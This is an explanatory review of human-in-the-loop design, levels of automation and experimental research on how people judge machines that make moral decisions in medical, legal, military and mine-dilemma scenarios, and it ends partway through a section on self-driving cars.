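# Human-in-the-loop design for autonomous decision support, and how people perceive machines that make moral judgments

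## The basic terms of human control and machine moral judgment

Human-in-the-loop design means building automated systems so that a person has to take part before the system acts. The idea has roots in aviation, weapons and machine learning, and now extends to hospitals, courts and public offices, where a machine's output can affect someone's health, liberty or income. Psychologists who study how people perceive machines that make or influence moral judgments ask whether people want a machine to decide such questions, what they expect it to choose, and whom they blame afterwards. Whether the human's final say has any effect matters in both fields, because people tend to accept machines in moral matters more readily when a human has that say.

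### One bed and two patients

In an invented hospital, software reads the monitors, laboratory results and nursing notes of every ward patient. Every five minutes it gives each patient a risk score, the estimated chance that the patient will deteriorate seriously within twelve hours. One intensive-care bed is free. A 78-year-old man with heart failure has a score of 60 per cent; he has waited since the morning, and a doctor has promised him the next bed. A 34-year-old woman with a blood infection has a score of 40 per cent, but the software estimates that intensive care would improve her chance of survival far more than his. It recommends her for the bed.

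The score is a prediction, so staff can check its accuracy by comparing many such scores with what happened to the patients. The recommendation is harder to check. Neither later events nor a perfectly accurate score can prove that the woman should have had the bed, because the answer depends on how much weight survival, urgency, waiting time and a promise each deserve. Choosing between the two patients is therefore a moral decision, a choice that people judge right or wrong because it affects the lives, rights or welfare of others.

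Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025), in the textbook chapter *Automation*, draw the same boundary in general terms. Software that only analyses can stop at an inference, while software that decides must also rely on assumptions about costs and values, whether or not anyone states them. If the invented hospital gave the bed to the patient with the highest risk score, it would have adopted the rule that the most endangered patient goes first, even if nobody there had discussed it.

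Kidney exchange is a real example of such a system. *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2023) describes software for patients whose willing donor, usually a spouse or relative, is not a suitable match. The software searches many such pairs for chains of exchange that match as many patients as possible. It also weighs each patient's age, time in the programme, distance from the transplant centre and chance of finding a donor elsewhere, and some patients stay on the waiting list as a result. Bonnefon and colleagues call this kind of system an explicit moral machine because it has to resolve moral dilemmas. An implicit moral machine is not meant to resolve them, but its mistakes can still hurt people, as when diagnostic software misdiagnoses a patient. The invented hospital's risk score would be an implicit moral machine on its own, but adding the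 bed recommendation makes the system an explicit one.

### Four functions and ten levels

The invented hospital has no single level of automation, because it automates some functions more than others. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work that a machine can take over into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function in a system to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic.

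| Function | What the software does | What the staff do | Degree of automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Reads monitors and laboratory results | Write nursing notes | High |
| Analysing information | Calculates every risk score | Nothing, unless someone doubts a score | Full |
| Selecting a decision | Recommends one patient | A doctor accepts the recommendation or picks someone else | Partial |
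| Carrying out the decision | Nothing | Nurses and porters move the patient | None |

The scheme also fits existing hospital work. The review *AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation* applies it to establishing which medicines a newly admitted patient takes and dealing with any mismatch in the records. Compiling the list counts as gathering information, finding discrepancies as analysis, and deciding what to do about each one as selecting a decision.

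People affected by automated decisions seem to care which function the machine performs. Barysė and Sarel (2023), in *Algorithms in the court*, asked 296 people in Lithuania how much automation would produce the fairest outcome at each stage of a judge's work. Respondents favoured an intermediate degree of automation for gathering information and lower degrees for analysing it, choosing the ruling and putting the ruling into effect. Respondents from the legal profession were more sceptical than the others about automating the last step. The survey was exploratory, and Lithuanian judges did not use AI directly at the time, so it is weak evidence about courts elsewhere. It does suggest that asking people whether they approve of "automated justice" combines functions that they would judge differently.

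Hornbæk and colleagues set out in full a finer, ten-level scale for selecting decisions. At level 1 the person gets no help. The machine offers all the options at level 2, a shortlist at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4, the level used in the invented hospital. At level 5 the machine carries out its suggestion if a person approves. At level 6 it gives the person a set time to object and then goes ahead. From level 7 upwards it acts by itself and informs people less and less, until at level 10 it ignores them.

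Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that the person's role changes in kind between levels 5 and 6. At level 5 nothing happens until a person approves it, while at level 6 the process runs without help unless a person uses a veto to redirect it. If the doctor on duty is busy with a cardiac arrest, the bed stays empty at level 5 until she returns, but at level 6 the woman gets it after the countdown. The numbered scale makes this difference easy to miss. Hornbæk and colleagues, for instance, assign "levels 5–8" to an aircraft system that takes control when the pilot fails to act, although a level 5 system could not do that because it would need the pilot's approval.

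### In, on and out of the loop

With a human in the loop, the machine cannot act until a person approves or decides. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the machine acts without any human input. The overseer is the person responsible for checking, approving, overriding or stopping the machine.

A decision-support system informs or recommends a decision that a person is meant to make. The legal article *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right not to be subject to automated decision-making* gives the example of software that classifies a photographed skin lesion as benign or malignant. The clinician looks at both the image and the classification, and may accept or reject the suggestion. Such a system keeps a human in the loop for the diagnosis, because there is no diagnosis until the clinician makes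 one.

People use these terms much more loosely than the definitions suggest. *Humanwashing* (2026) traces the metaphor to two different loops. In control engineering, a loop runs from a sensor through a controller to an actuator and back, and a person in it helps control the system. In everyday speech, a person in the loop is merely kept informed. A doctor who receives a message after the bed has been allocated is in the loop only in the everyday sense. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that three fields have each passed on a different role for the human: in aviation, preventing unintended harm; in weapons, authorising consequential actions; and in machine learning, supplying feedback from which the model learns.

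Some authors use the phrase for nearly the opposite arrangement. In *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, Cheng and Cheng (2026) use "human in the loop" for systems in which the AI drives the process and people step in selectively. They use "AI in the loop" for systems in which the person remains the main decision-maker. They take this distinction from *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* by Natarajan and colleagues (2024), whose examples include a physician who selects and tailors a treatment plan from candidates that the AI generates. A hospital that buys a product with "a human in the loop" therefore learns little from the label, and would learn more by asking what the product does when the human does nothing.

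The loop categories describe only the person's position. Baum and Laux count a person whose sign-off is mandatory as in the loop, however routine the sign-off has become, so a doctor who approves every recommendation unread still qualifies. They add that effective oversight also requires ability, information and authority. *Losing Humanity* (2012), the Human Rights Watch report that popularised the three loop categories in the debate about weapons, also considered the quality of supervision. It classed a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if supervision was so limited that the human was effectively out of the loop. Human Rights Watch held that no fully autonomous weapon existed yet, but it reported doubts about how well people could supervise simpler, automatic defences, such as an American system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. It quoted the military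 analyst Peter W. Singer, who said that the operator had half a second to override the system and that few operators were willing to challenge it. Such worries led to demands for meaningful human control, under which a system must respond to human reasons and its actions must be traceable to a person who understands it.

Half a second is an extreme case of a common difficulty. A judge passing sentence makes a one-off decision and can usually stop to think while the facts of the case stay the same. In a continuous decision task, such as driving or intensive care, decisions follow one another while the situation keeps changing. The invented hospital has both kinds of decision. A doctor can spend ten minutes choosing between the man and the woman, but the software produces 2,400 scores an hour for the 200 patients on the wards. If each new score could change a drug dose, no doctor could approve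 every change.

Baum and Laux use a self-driving car to show that one person can have several control roles at once. The car prompts its driver to confirm a lane change, so the driver is in the loop for lane changes. It also picks a route that the driver may override, which puts the driver on the loop for navigation. In an emergency, it brakes faster than anyone could correct it. The driver can influence the braking only beforehand, by adjusting its sensitivity, which Baum and Laux call anticipatory control. Another arrangement is deferral, in which the machine passes some cases to a person instead of deciding them.

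### Moral roles and moral choices

A machine can play different parts in a moral decision, and the person's position alone does not determine which. It may decide, as the hospital software would if it assigned the bed without asking anyone. It may advise, as the software does now. An artificial moral adviser is a system that tells a person what to do on a moral question, or helps them work it out, and leaves the decision to them. The software could also enforce rules that people have already set. If the hospital's ethics committee had ruled that nobody may withdraw a promised bed, the software could block the woman's transfer. Or it could carry out a person's choice, reserving the bed and calling the porters once the doctor has picked a patient.

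Real systems can fit more than one of these roles. In the kidney exchange, people set the priorities, which looks like rule enforcement, yet no person selects the individual who stays on the list. Bonnefon and colleagues describe machines as moral proxies, which people send to act for them or use to disguise their own conduct. For example, a hospital manager who wanted to favour younger patients could adjust the software's weights and then present the outcome as a technical finding.

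People can perceive a machine as a moral agent even if it isn't one, and most of the evidence concerns this perception. Bonnefon and colleagues take no position on whether machines are moral agents, and they treat the perception as a matter of degree. Perceiving moral agency is part of mind perception, the extent to which people credit a being with agency (thinking and planning) and experience (feeling).

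Much of this research contrasts utilitarian and deontological choices. A utilitarian choice is meant to produce the best total outcome for everyone affected. In the invented hospital, that means giving the bed to the woman, because she would benefit more from it. A deontological choice follows a duty or prohibition regardless of the outcome, which here means giving the bed to the man, because a doctor promised it to him.

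Experiments often use a starker case, in which someone can save several people by sacrificing one. Making the sacrifice is called the utilitarian choice, and refusing is called the deontological choice. These terms describe what a person chooses, which doesn't reliably show their reasons. A doctor might give the man the bed out of respect for the promise, or because the man is a friend.

### Trust, reliance and acceptance

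"Trusting" a machine can mean several things, which researchers measure differently. Trust is an attitude towards a system, and researchers usually measure it by asking people for a rating, such as how far the doctor agrees that the software is dependable. Reliance is acting on what the system recommends, and researchers can measure it by, for example, counting how often the doctor changes her choice of patient after seeing the recommendation. Acceptance is willingness to have the system in use at all, and researchers measure it by surveying people, who may never use the system themselves, on whether they would agree to let it decide or advise.

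How much people trust a system doesn't always match how much they use it. A tired doctor who distrusts the software may follow it because she has no time to examine both patients. Her colleague may think highly of it but ignore it because he already knows the patients. Hornbæk and colleagues cite an experiment by Roy and colleagues in which people operating a simulated crane chose between automation and manual control. Their choice depended on both how accurate they thought the automation was and how easy they found the task to do themselves, so low use of a system is poor evidence of low trust.

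Opinions and behaviour diverged more sharply in an economic game that Bonnefon and colleagues report. Players expected a machine partner to cooperate as much as a human one, yet 75 per cent returned the trust of a human and only 34 per cent returned that of a machine. The game tested how people treat machines, not whether they take advice from them, but it is a reason for caution when a study draws conclusions about behaviour from ratings.

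More reliance is not always better, because a doctor who follows every recommendation also follows the wrong ones. A useful experiment therefore has to include some bad advice and count separately how often people follow it.

### What human-centred design adds

Terms such as "human-in-the-loop" describe who can act while a system is running. Human-centred design starts earlier, with the needs, abilities and values of users and other affected people, and includes testing the system with them. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, traces the approach in computing to the 1980s, when designers built machines mainly for experts and often neglected everyone else. Xu wants AI developed for people and with them, and insists that humans keep ultimate authority over it.

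The invented hospital could meet the minimum requirement of a human in the loop by putting an "approve" button on a screen. A human-centred design team would also find out whether a night doctor with eleven sick patients has time to judge a recommendation, and whether her screen shows that a colleague has promised the man the bed. It would ask patients and families whether expected benefit should outweigh a promise, since they will live with the result and never see the screen. If tests showed that doctors approved every recommendation within two seconds, the team would have reason to ask for their approval less often, and to give them more time and information when it did.

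## Whether people want machines to make moral decisions

In studies, most people prefer that a human rather than a machine make life-and-death decisions. One influential explanation is that people want moral decision-makers to be able to think and feel, and machines seem to fall short on both. Research on mind perception calls these capacities agency and experience. People usually attribute a lot of both to an adult human, but only some agency and almost no experience to a computer.

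Agency clearly matters in moral decisions. People blame young children less than adults partly because children seem less able to think through what they are doing. The role of experience, the capacity to feel, is less obvious because psychologists had mostly linked it with being the victim of a wrong. In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), Bigman and Gray argued that it also matters for whoever makes the decision. They drew on the philosopher David Hume's view that moral judgment needs sentiment as well as reason, and on research that treats empathy as a core part of moral judgment. On this view, the software in the invented hospital might estimate the woman's chance of survival perfectly and still seem unfit to choose, because it cannot feel what a broken promise would mean to the man.

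### Machines and humans in the same role

Bigman and Gray tested the idea in nine studies. They recruited adults in the United States and Canada through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In most of the studies, each participant read a short text in which either a human or a machine made the decision. Participants then rated how much they agreed that it was appropriate for that human or machine to make such decisions, that it should be the one to make them, and that it should be forbidden from making them. Bigman and Gray reversed the last rating and averaged all three to get a permissibility score from 1 to 5.

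| Decision | Machine | Human | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 2.80 | 4.33 | 1.53 |
| Parole | 1.80 | 3.42 | 1.62 |
| Risky surgery, child dies | 1.91 | 2.81 | 0.90 |
| Drone strike, four children die | 1.69 | 2.97 | 1.28 |
| Drone strike, good and bad outcomes combined | 1.90 | 3.53 | 1.63 |
| Risky surgery, child recovers | 2.71 | 3.43 | 0.72 |

The driving study was the simplest. Participants read that driving sometimes involves life-and-death decisions, and that either a human driver or an autonomous program would make them in a new car model. The text did not describe an accident or a choice, so participants could have given the program a low score because they expected it to choose badly, or to choose something they disapproved of, such as sacrificing its passenger to save more pedestrians.

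The military and medical stories addressed this problem by specifying both the decision and its result. In the military story, a computer or a colonel orders a missile strike on a suspected terrorist in a crowded suburb. In the bad version, the strike misses him and kills four children on their way to school. In the good version, it kills him and causes only minor injuries to a few civilians. The good outcome raised scores for both deciders, but the gap between their scores did not change reliably.

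In the medical story, a car has hit a child, who will probably be paralysed for life. An operation could repair his spinal cord but has a 5 per cent chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. Either a doctor or a computer called HealthComp decides to operate. Even when the boy recovered completely, participants rated HealthComp 2.71 and the doctor 3.43. This gap was the smallest in the set, and the comparison is probably the fairest because the decision was the same, the outcome was good and the text mentioned nobody's emotions.

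Some of the other comparisons favoured the human from the start. The parole scenario compared a supercomputer for "calculations, estimates, and decision-making" with a committee of legal experts, mental health experts and community representatives, and participants read that victims' emotional testimony was important. Several stories described the machine as "totally lacking in emotional compassion", which almost invites disapproval. But when Bigman and Gray repeated the failed drone strike scenario without that phrase, the gap shrank only from 1.28 to 1.12.

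Participants did not always want the human to decide. The doctor whose patient died scored 2.81, below the midpoint of the scale, perhaps because some participants thought that nobody should operate without the parents' consent. Bigman and Gray define aversion as a lower rating for a machine than for a human, so they can find aversion to machines even where people are uneasy about both.

### How much the missing mind explains

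Participants also rated the decider's mind. In the parole study, they gave the committee 3.88 out of 5 for agency and 3.70 for experience, and the computer 2.73 and 1.20. To see whether these differences could account for the gap in permissibility, Bigman and Gray used mediation analysis, a statistical method that separates the part of an effect that might operate through another variable from the rest. The method estimates how much the kind of decider changes perceived mind, and then how well perceived mind predicts permissibility among people who read about the same kind of decider. Multiplying the two estimates gives the part of the gap attributed to perceived mind.

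For parole, agency accounted for roughly 0.8 of the gap of about 1.6 points and experience for 0.2, while neither explained the remaining 0.6. For the drone strike that killed the children, however, experience accounted for about 0.9 of the 1.3 points. For the successful surgery, only agency's contribution was statistically reliable. The results support the general claim that perceived mind is related to acceptance, but they don't settle whether thinking or feeling matters more.

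Mediation analysis also does not establish that a lack of perceived mind causes the aversion, because Bigman and Gray randomly assigned people to read about a human or a machine, but did not randomly assign beliefs about its mind. A machine is also less familiar than a doctor and harder to punish, and either difference could lower both ratings. Disapproving of a decider could even lead people to attribute less mind to it. A result from the military study hints at this. Participants credited the deciders with more mind after a successful strike than after a failed one (2.89 against 2.56), although a strike's success is poor evidence that the decider can feel fear or pain.

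Bigman and Gray ran a stronger test by changing a human decider's apparent mind to see whether acceptance changed too. They described a colonel as having high or low agency and high or low experience. High agency raised his permissibility score from 2.71 to 3.27, and high experience raised it from 2.76 to 3.24. Perceived mind can therefore affect whom people accept as a moral decider, at least when the decider is human.

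### Machines that seem to feel

The equivalent test with a machine had a less clear result. Bigman and Gray played participants a recording of HealthComp, which either spoke in a flat computer voice and said it had no emotions, or spoke expressively and claimed to have them. The expressive voice raised perceived experience from 1.14 to 1.95, but permissibility rose only from 2.29 to 2.43, a difference that chance could easily produce.

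Bigman and Gray suggest that two effects cancelled out. Seeming able to feel may make a machine more acceptable as a decision-maker but also more unnerving (the "uncanny valley"). Their statistics fit this account, since the emotional voice was associated with lower permissibility after controlling for perceived mind. Another explanation is that most participants probably did not believe the voice, since a score of 1.95 is still close to the bottom of the scale. The study therefore provides little evidence about how people would treat a machine they believed could feel.

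Written descriptions can change such beliefs far more. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which 2,702 US adults read about an imaginary assistant called Corion. Some texts described Corion as autonomous, meaning it chose its own goals and acted independently, and some described it as sentient, meaning it could sense and feel. In one experiment, describing Corion as sentient raised its perceived sentience from 6 to 69 on a 100-point scale.

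Both descriptions led people to perceive more mind in Corion and to give AI in general more moral consideration, such as agreeing that fairness applies to it. Sentience had the larger effect on perceived mind. Autonomy made people see AI as slightly more harmful in all three experiments that varied it, but sentience did so in only one of three. Pauketat and colleagues did not ask whether Corion should make moral decisions, so the link to Bigman and Gray's explanation is an inference. But autonomy overlaps with agency, one of the two qualities people seem to want in a moral decision-maker. If designers make a machine seem more able to decide for itself, people may find it both better qualified and more threatening.

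### Machines that decide better

Accuracy is a simpler argument for using a machine, and Bigman and Gray tested it in two ways. They first asked 201 people whether the doctor or HealthComp should decide about the child's surgery. When both had a success rate of 75 per cent, 7 per cent of participants chose the machine. When the machine's rate rose to 95 per cent and the doctor's stayed at 75, about 72 per cent chose the machine. The other 28 per cent or so chose the doctor, even though the doctor's failure rate was 25 per cent and the machine's was 5.

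Other participants read about only one decider, with a success rate of either 75 or 95 per cent, and rated how permissible it was for that decider to make the decision. The higher success rate had no reliable effect on their ratings. The machine with a 95 per cent success rate scored 2.63 and a doctor with an average record scored 2.94, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance.

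Bigman and Gray attribute the contrast to how visible the comparison was. Everyone who rated a single decider had read that doctors succeed 75 per cent of the time on average, but they had to make the comparison themselves. People who chose between two deciders saw the two success rates side by side.

The question had also changed. A forced choice counts even a slight preference as a full vote, which helps to explain why nearly everyone picked the doctor when the success rates were equal. A large advantage in accuracy can outweigh that slight preference and change most of the votes. On the rating scale, people judged whether it was appropriate for this decider to make such decisions at all. Someone could answer that it is wrong to leave a child's life to a computer and still pick the computer if the alternative were a doctor who fails more often. In the invented hospital, telling families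 that the software is 95 per cent accurate might not make them any happier with it, but they might ask for it if they also saw the doctors' record.

### Leaving the last word to a person

More people supported using the machine when it had a smaller role. Bigman and Gray offered 100 people three ways to decide about the surgery. Four chose HealthComp alone, 32 chose the doctor alone, and 64 chose the doctor with advice from HealthComp. So 96 wanted the doctor to decide, and 68 wanted the machine to have some part in the decision.

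The study was small, and Bigman and Gray urge caution in interpreting it. Some people may have chosen the advised doctor simply as a compromise. No option had a human on the loop, so the study did not measure support for that arrangement. Participants also did not learn how the doctor would use the advice, so the most popular option could include a doctor who approved every recommendation without reading it.

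Other research suggests that people may be satisfied with very little control. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) gave people forecasting tasks with money at stake and let them choose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm they knew was imperfect. People were much more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even if only slightly, and allowing larger changes made little further difference. They also forecast better because they relied on the algorithm more.

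Forecasting is not a moral decision, and these participants kept control for themselves, whereas Bigman and Gray's participants gave it to a doctor. If the finding holds despite these differences, a hospital could win acceptance for its software by letting doctors override it, even if this hardly ever changed the outcome. Public approval of a system with a human in charge would then be poor evidence that the human has much influence.

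### Enforcing rules that people have set

The machines in these moral stories all either decided what should happen or advised on it. People may react differently to a machine that only enforces a rule, as the hospital software would if it held staff to an ethics committee's ruling on promised beds. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, call this role "moral compliance" and examine it in five experiments.

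In the first, participants read about an athletic shoe company that used either an AI system called Evalu8 or one of its executives to check that its factories met ethical standards. People were somewhat more willing to buy the shoes when the AI did the checking (4.88 versus 4.53 on a 7-point scale). Australian students responded the same way to companies selling milk and T-shirts. The difference was largest in a study of a bank, where a combined rating of how appropriate the arrangement was and how willing people were to bank there was 5.24 for the AI and 4.21 for the human.

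Nyilasy and colleagues think people prefer the AI because they don't suspect it of ulterior motives. In the bank study, participants rated such motives at 3.02 for the AI and 4.36 for the human. An AI does not want a bonus, for example, so it has no reason to overlook a bad supplier. A machine's lack of human desires may therefore be an advantage when someone else has already decided what is right, although it is a disadvantage when the machine has to decide that itself.

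However, the comparison favored the AI, because the stories told participants that the executives' pay depended on the company's profits, which gave the executives a reason to cheat. An independent inspector would have compared better with the AI. A direct test also failed to show that suspicion of the human's motives explains the AI's lead. Nyilasy and colleagues told some participants that the AI or the executive had previously put profit ahead of ethics. If the explanation were right, giving both this history should have reduced the AI's lead, but the lead stayed almost exactly the same. The researchers point out that participants still suspected the human more than the AI, so the explanation remains plausible but unproven.

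Their fifth experiment compared the two roles directly. The 302 participants read about a clothing company that wanted to avoid forced labour in its supply chain. Half read that the company had already adopted outside standards and needed someone to apply them, while the other half read that it needed someone to define the standards. Participants then used a slider from 0 (fully favouring the human) to 100 (fully favouring the AI) to show whether they thought Evalu8 or a human called Everett would produce the more ethical outcome.

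The average was 46.89 for applying standards and 34.47 for defining them. People clearly preferred the human for deciding the rules and were almost evenly divided over who should enforce them. The AI did less badly as an enforcer than as a rule-maker, but Nyilasy and colleagues overstate this result when they summarise their research as showing that people rate AI above humans in compliance roles. The AI may have lost its earlier lead because the researchers had replaced the executive with Everett and described the temptation to cheat as the company's, but they had also changed how they measured preference, so the cause is uncertain.

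Participants' reasons fit the distinction between the roles. Among those who read about applying standards, 35 per cent mentioned the AI's lack of ulterior motives, compared with 18 per cent of those who read about defining them. The idea that moral matters need a human came up in 33 per cent of the first group's answers and 52 per cent of the second group's.

In practice the two roles can be hard to separate. A rule against withdrawing a promised bed is harder to apply if the man's condition improves, or if the doctor said only that he would "probably" get it. Software that settles such cases is interpreting the rule, and people who welcomed it for enforcing rules might object to that.

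### Acceptance across a hundred uses

In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) studied a much wider range of cases than these experiments did. They listed 100 ways to use or treat AI and asked 589 US adults to rate 12 each, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). The sample matched the population by sex, age and political affiliation. Letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons was rated least acceptable, at 1.31. Criminal sentencing without human review scored 1.85, and robot surgery with no doctor present scored 1.90.

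Passenger planes without pilots on board (1.94) and a romantic relationship with a robot (1.89) scored just as badly, though neither involves a moral dilemma in the usual sense. Bigman and Gray had acknowledged that they did not test whether the aversion is specific to moral decisions. These ratings suggest that some of the aversion may be a wider objection to leaving machines unsupervised when lives are at risk, or to letting them take over human roles.

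Eriksson and colleagues also asked participants whether each use was risky, benefited someone, was dishonest, was unnatural or reduced accountability. Together these five qualities predicted 91 per cent of the variation in average acceptability, while risk and benefit alone predicted 70 per cent. These figures may be high partly because the same participants judged the qualities and then rated acceptability, and kept their answers consistent. When the researchers gave equal weight to the perceptions of those who accepted a use and those who rejected it, the five qualities predicted 47 per cent.

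The survey did not include perceived mind among the five, so it cannot show whether perceived mind matters more or less than they do. It did find objections that a study of perceived mind alone might miss. For sentencing without human review, 91 per cent of participants ticked "risky" and 62 per cent ticked "reduces accountability". These objections concern the arrangement as much as the machine's inner life, and human review might answer them. Eriksson and colleagues did not include a matching item in which a judge reviews the AI's sentence, so their figures cannot show how much review would increase acceptance.

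### Short stories and real machines

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people's reactions to short descriptions. Someone who reads that HealthComp is an "autonomous statistics-based computer system" has to imagine the rest, and may draw on films to do so. Participants also have no personal stake, since the child in the story is a stranger and they lose nothing by choosing the doctor with the worse record. Bigman and Gray acknowledge this second problem and say the aversion could be weaker or stronger among people who do have a stake. They also cite Gogoll and Uhl (2018), who found in economic games that people preferred delegating decisions to humans over machines, so at least some of the evidence goes beyond rating scales.

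Most participants were online survey takers in English-speaking countries. Bigman and Gray suggest that attitudes might differ in Japan, where people may be more used to robots.

Their participants also answered before language models were widely used, when few people had discussed a moral question with a machine. Researchers have since asked people to judge moral advice written by language models, which tests views of a machine adviser more directly than asking about an imaginary computer. Familiarity does seem to go with acceptance. Eriksson and colleagues found that people with more experience of AI rated its uses as more acceptable, but the correlation was modest (0.22), and people who already like AI may use it more. Pauketat and colleagues found that describing Corion as sentient increased support for banning advanced AI in an early experiment, reduced it in one that followed the release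 of ChatGPT, and had no effect in the last. They suggest that changing news coverage might explain the reversal, but they had also changed how they presented the descriptions.

The preference for human deciders looks more durable. The 2025 ratings of unsupervised sentencing and surgery were very low even though chatbots were familiar by then. When Nyilasy and colleagues asked who should define a company's labour standards, a decision that puts no lives at immediate risk, participants still leaned clearly towards Everett, the human.

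## Which moral choices people expect and approve from machines

People who dislike the idea of a machine making moral decisions may still have firm views about what it should choose. To test whether people judge machines by a different standard, researchers again put a human or a robot in the same dilemma, but also vary whether the agent sacrifices one person to save several or refuses. If the standards differ, the gap between ratings of the human and the robot will depend on the agent's choice, whereas general disapproval of machines making moral decisions would lower the robot's ratings whatever it did.

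### The runaway train in the mine

The best-known experiments of this kind use a scenario set in a coal mine. A repairman, or an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot", is checking the rail switches when a train carrying four miners loses its brakes. The train will hit a wall and kill all four unless the repairman or robot switches it onto a side rail, where it would kill one miner working with a headset on.

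Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) introduced the scenario in *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?* According to the review in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, participants found the sacrifice more permissible for the robot than for the human, and far fewer said the robot was wrong to make it. They blamed the human much more for acting than for not acting, but blamed the robot almost as much for not acting as for acting.

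*Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2016) followed this up with three experiments on about 2,000 Mechanical Turk workers. Participants rated blame on a slider from none to the most possible. The table gives the average ratings from the two experiments that found a difference.

| Experiment | Agent | Blame for acting | Blame for not acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, with pictures | Human | 47.9 | 27.8 |
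| 1, with pictures | Mechanical robot | 24.0 | 31.4 |
| 3, text only | Human | 53.0 | 22.3 |
| 3, text only | Robot | about 26 | about 26 |
| 3, with a picture | Human | 49.9 | 32.2 |
| 3, with a picture | Mechanical robot | 33.6 | 38.7 |

The averages suggest that most of the difference in blame between robots and humans comes from leniency towards the robot that acts. Robots that sacrificed the one miner got 16 to 27 points less blame than humans who did, while robots that stood by got only about 4 to 7 points more than humans who stood by. Researchers often summarise this result as people blaming robots for failing to act, which emphasises the smaller difference. Some participants would not blame a machine for anything and set the slider to zero, which lowers all the robot's scores. But the pattern remained when Malle and Scheutz left out everyone who had explicitly rejected the robot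 as a target of blame.

The effect is fragile, though. In the first experiment, it disappeared when the story described directing the train "toward the single miner" instead of switching it onto the side rail. The second experiment, the largest with 941 participants, did not reliably find it. In the third, the statistics were borderline. The reported p-value for the text-only comparison is .031, which matches a one-sided test and would be about .06 in the usual two-sided one. None of the three experiments found a reliable human-robot difference when participants simply said whether the decision was morally wrong.

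### What the robot looks like

To find out what people picture when they read the word "robot", Malle and Scheutz also illustrated the story with a human, a humanoid robot, a mechanical-looking robot or a stationary AI, using the same text for both robots. In the first experiment, participants blamed the humanoid robot about 10 points more for acting than for not acting, as they did with the human, but blamed the mechanical robot about 7 points less for acting. Malle and Scheutz suggest that a mechanical body brings to mind a cold, rational decision-maker that feels no guilt, which makes the sacrifice seem less blameworthy.

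A direct comparison of the two robots fell short of statistical significance (p = .11), which weakens the evidence that appearance made the difference. The stationary AI also fits this explanation poorly, because it looked the least human of the four, yet participants blamed it in the same pattern as the human. Malle and Scheutz suspect that most people have no mental image of an "AI" and fall back on general ideas of right and wrong.

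Laakasuo and colleagues at the University of Helsinki had participants read trolley-like stories about a human, an ordinary robot, a somewhat humanoid robot called iRobot or a very humanlike one called iClooney. Neuroscience News' *The Appearance of Robots Affects Our Perception of the Morality* reports that people considered the humanoid robots' decisions less ethical than the same decisions by a human or a traditional-looking robot. In the American experiments, by contrast, a humanlike body made people treat a robot more like a person. Some of the disagreement may be because blame and ethical quality are different measures. Still, a designer could not count on a humanlike appearance to make a machine's moral decisions more acceptable.

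### When people want the machine to save fewer

People don't always want machines to be utilitarian, though the mine scenario might suggest they do. In marine rescue stories used by Sundvall and colleagues, two drunk people have caused an emergency that also endangers an innocent person, and the rescuer must choose between saving the two and saving the one. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* reports that participants judged a robot's decision as bad if it saved the two who had caused the accident, but accepted either choice from a human lifeguard.

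Perhaps people allow a human some discretion in an emergency but expect a machine to get the answer right, including by taking into account who is at fault. The same article reports that people accept a human's decision to medicate a patient by force but reject the same decision by a machine, even if the circumstances and results are identical. Yet they accept both human and robot nurses disobeying an order that would violate a patient's autonomy. People's standards for machines seem to depend on what the decision does to someone, and a single rule such as "save the most lives" does not capture them.

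### Different norms or different blame

Other teams have had mixed results with the human-robot difference. In *Should Robots Kill?*, Hristova and Grinberg compared human and artificial agents in similar dilemmas in Bulgaria. Several of their findings seem to agree with the American ones, although the sample was small. An early Japanese study by Komatsu did not find the American pattern, but its methods differed from the original. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021) therefore tried again in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, with a carefully matched translation and 503 Japanese participants, and then ran a second experiment in both countries at once. This time, people in both Japan and the United States gave more blame to robots that failed to intervene. Two of the three researchers had worked on the original study, so this was not an independent replication.

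Komatsu and colleagues also separate two kinds of judgment that can be confused when people speak of "different moral norms". A norm judgment is about what an agent may or should do, and people can make it before anything happens. A blame judgment comes afterwards and takes the agent's reasons into account. Earlier work had found that people blamed robots and humans differently even when they applied the same norms to both. Komatsu and colleagues suggest that people can easily imagine why a man would freeze at the switch, and forgive him for it, but cannot do the same for a robot. If so, the results reflect which choices people are ready to excuse more than which choice they want from a robot.

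The human-robot difference may vanish when the norm is clear. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham used stories about automated driving, medicine and the military in which an agent either followed or broke a norm. Participants blamed norm-breakers more, and this did not depend on whether the agent was a human or a machine. In the mine dilemma, by contrast, the agent has to break one norm or another, either by killing someone or by letting four people die. The human-robot difference has replicated in some such dilemmas, but it is small and depends on wording, and there is no good reason to assume that it extends to everyday failures.

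### Cars that could sacrifice their passengers

The moral choices of self-driving cars are a more personal matter, because the people judging them might one day be passengers. For *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) ran six online surveys with 1,928 US participants. In one, 76 per cent said it would be more moral for a car to sacrifice its single passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended heavily on the number of lives at stake, and only 23 per cent approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian.

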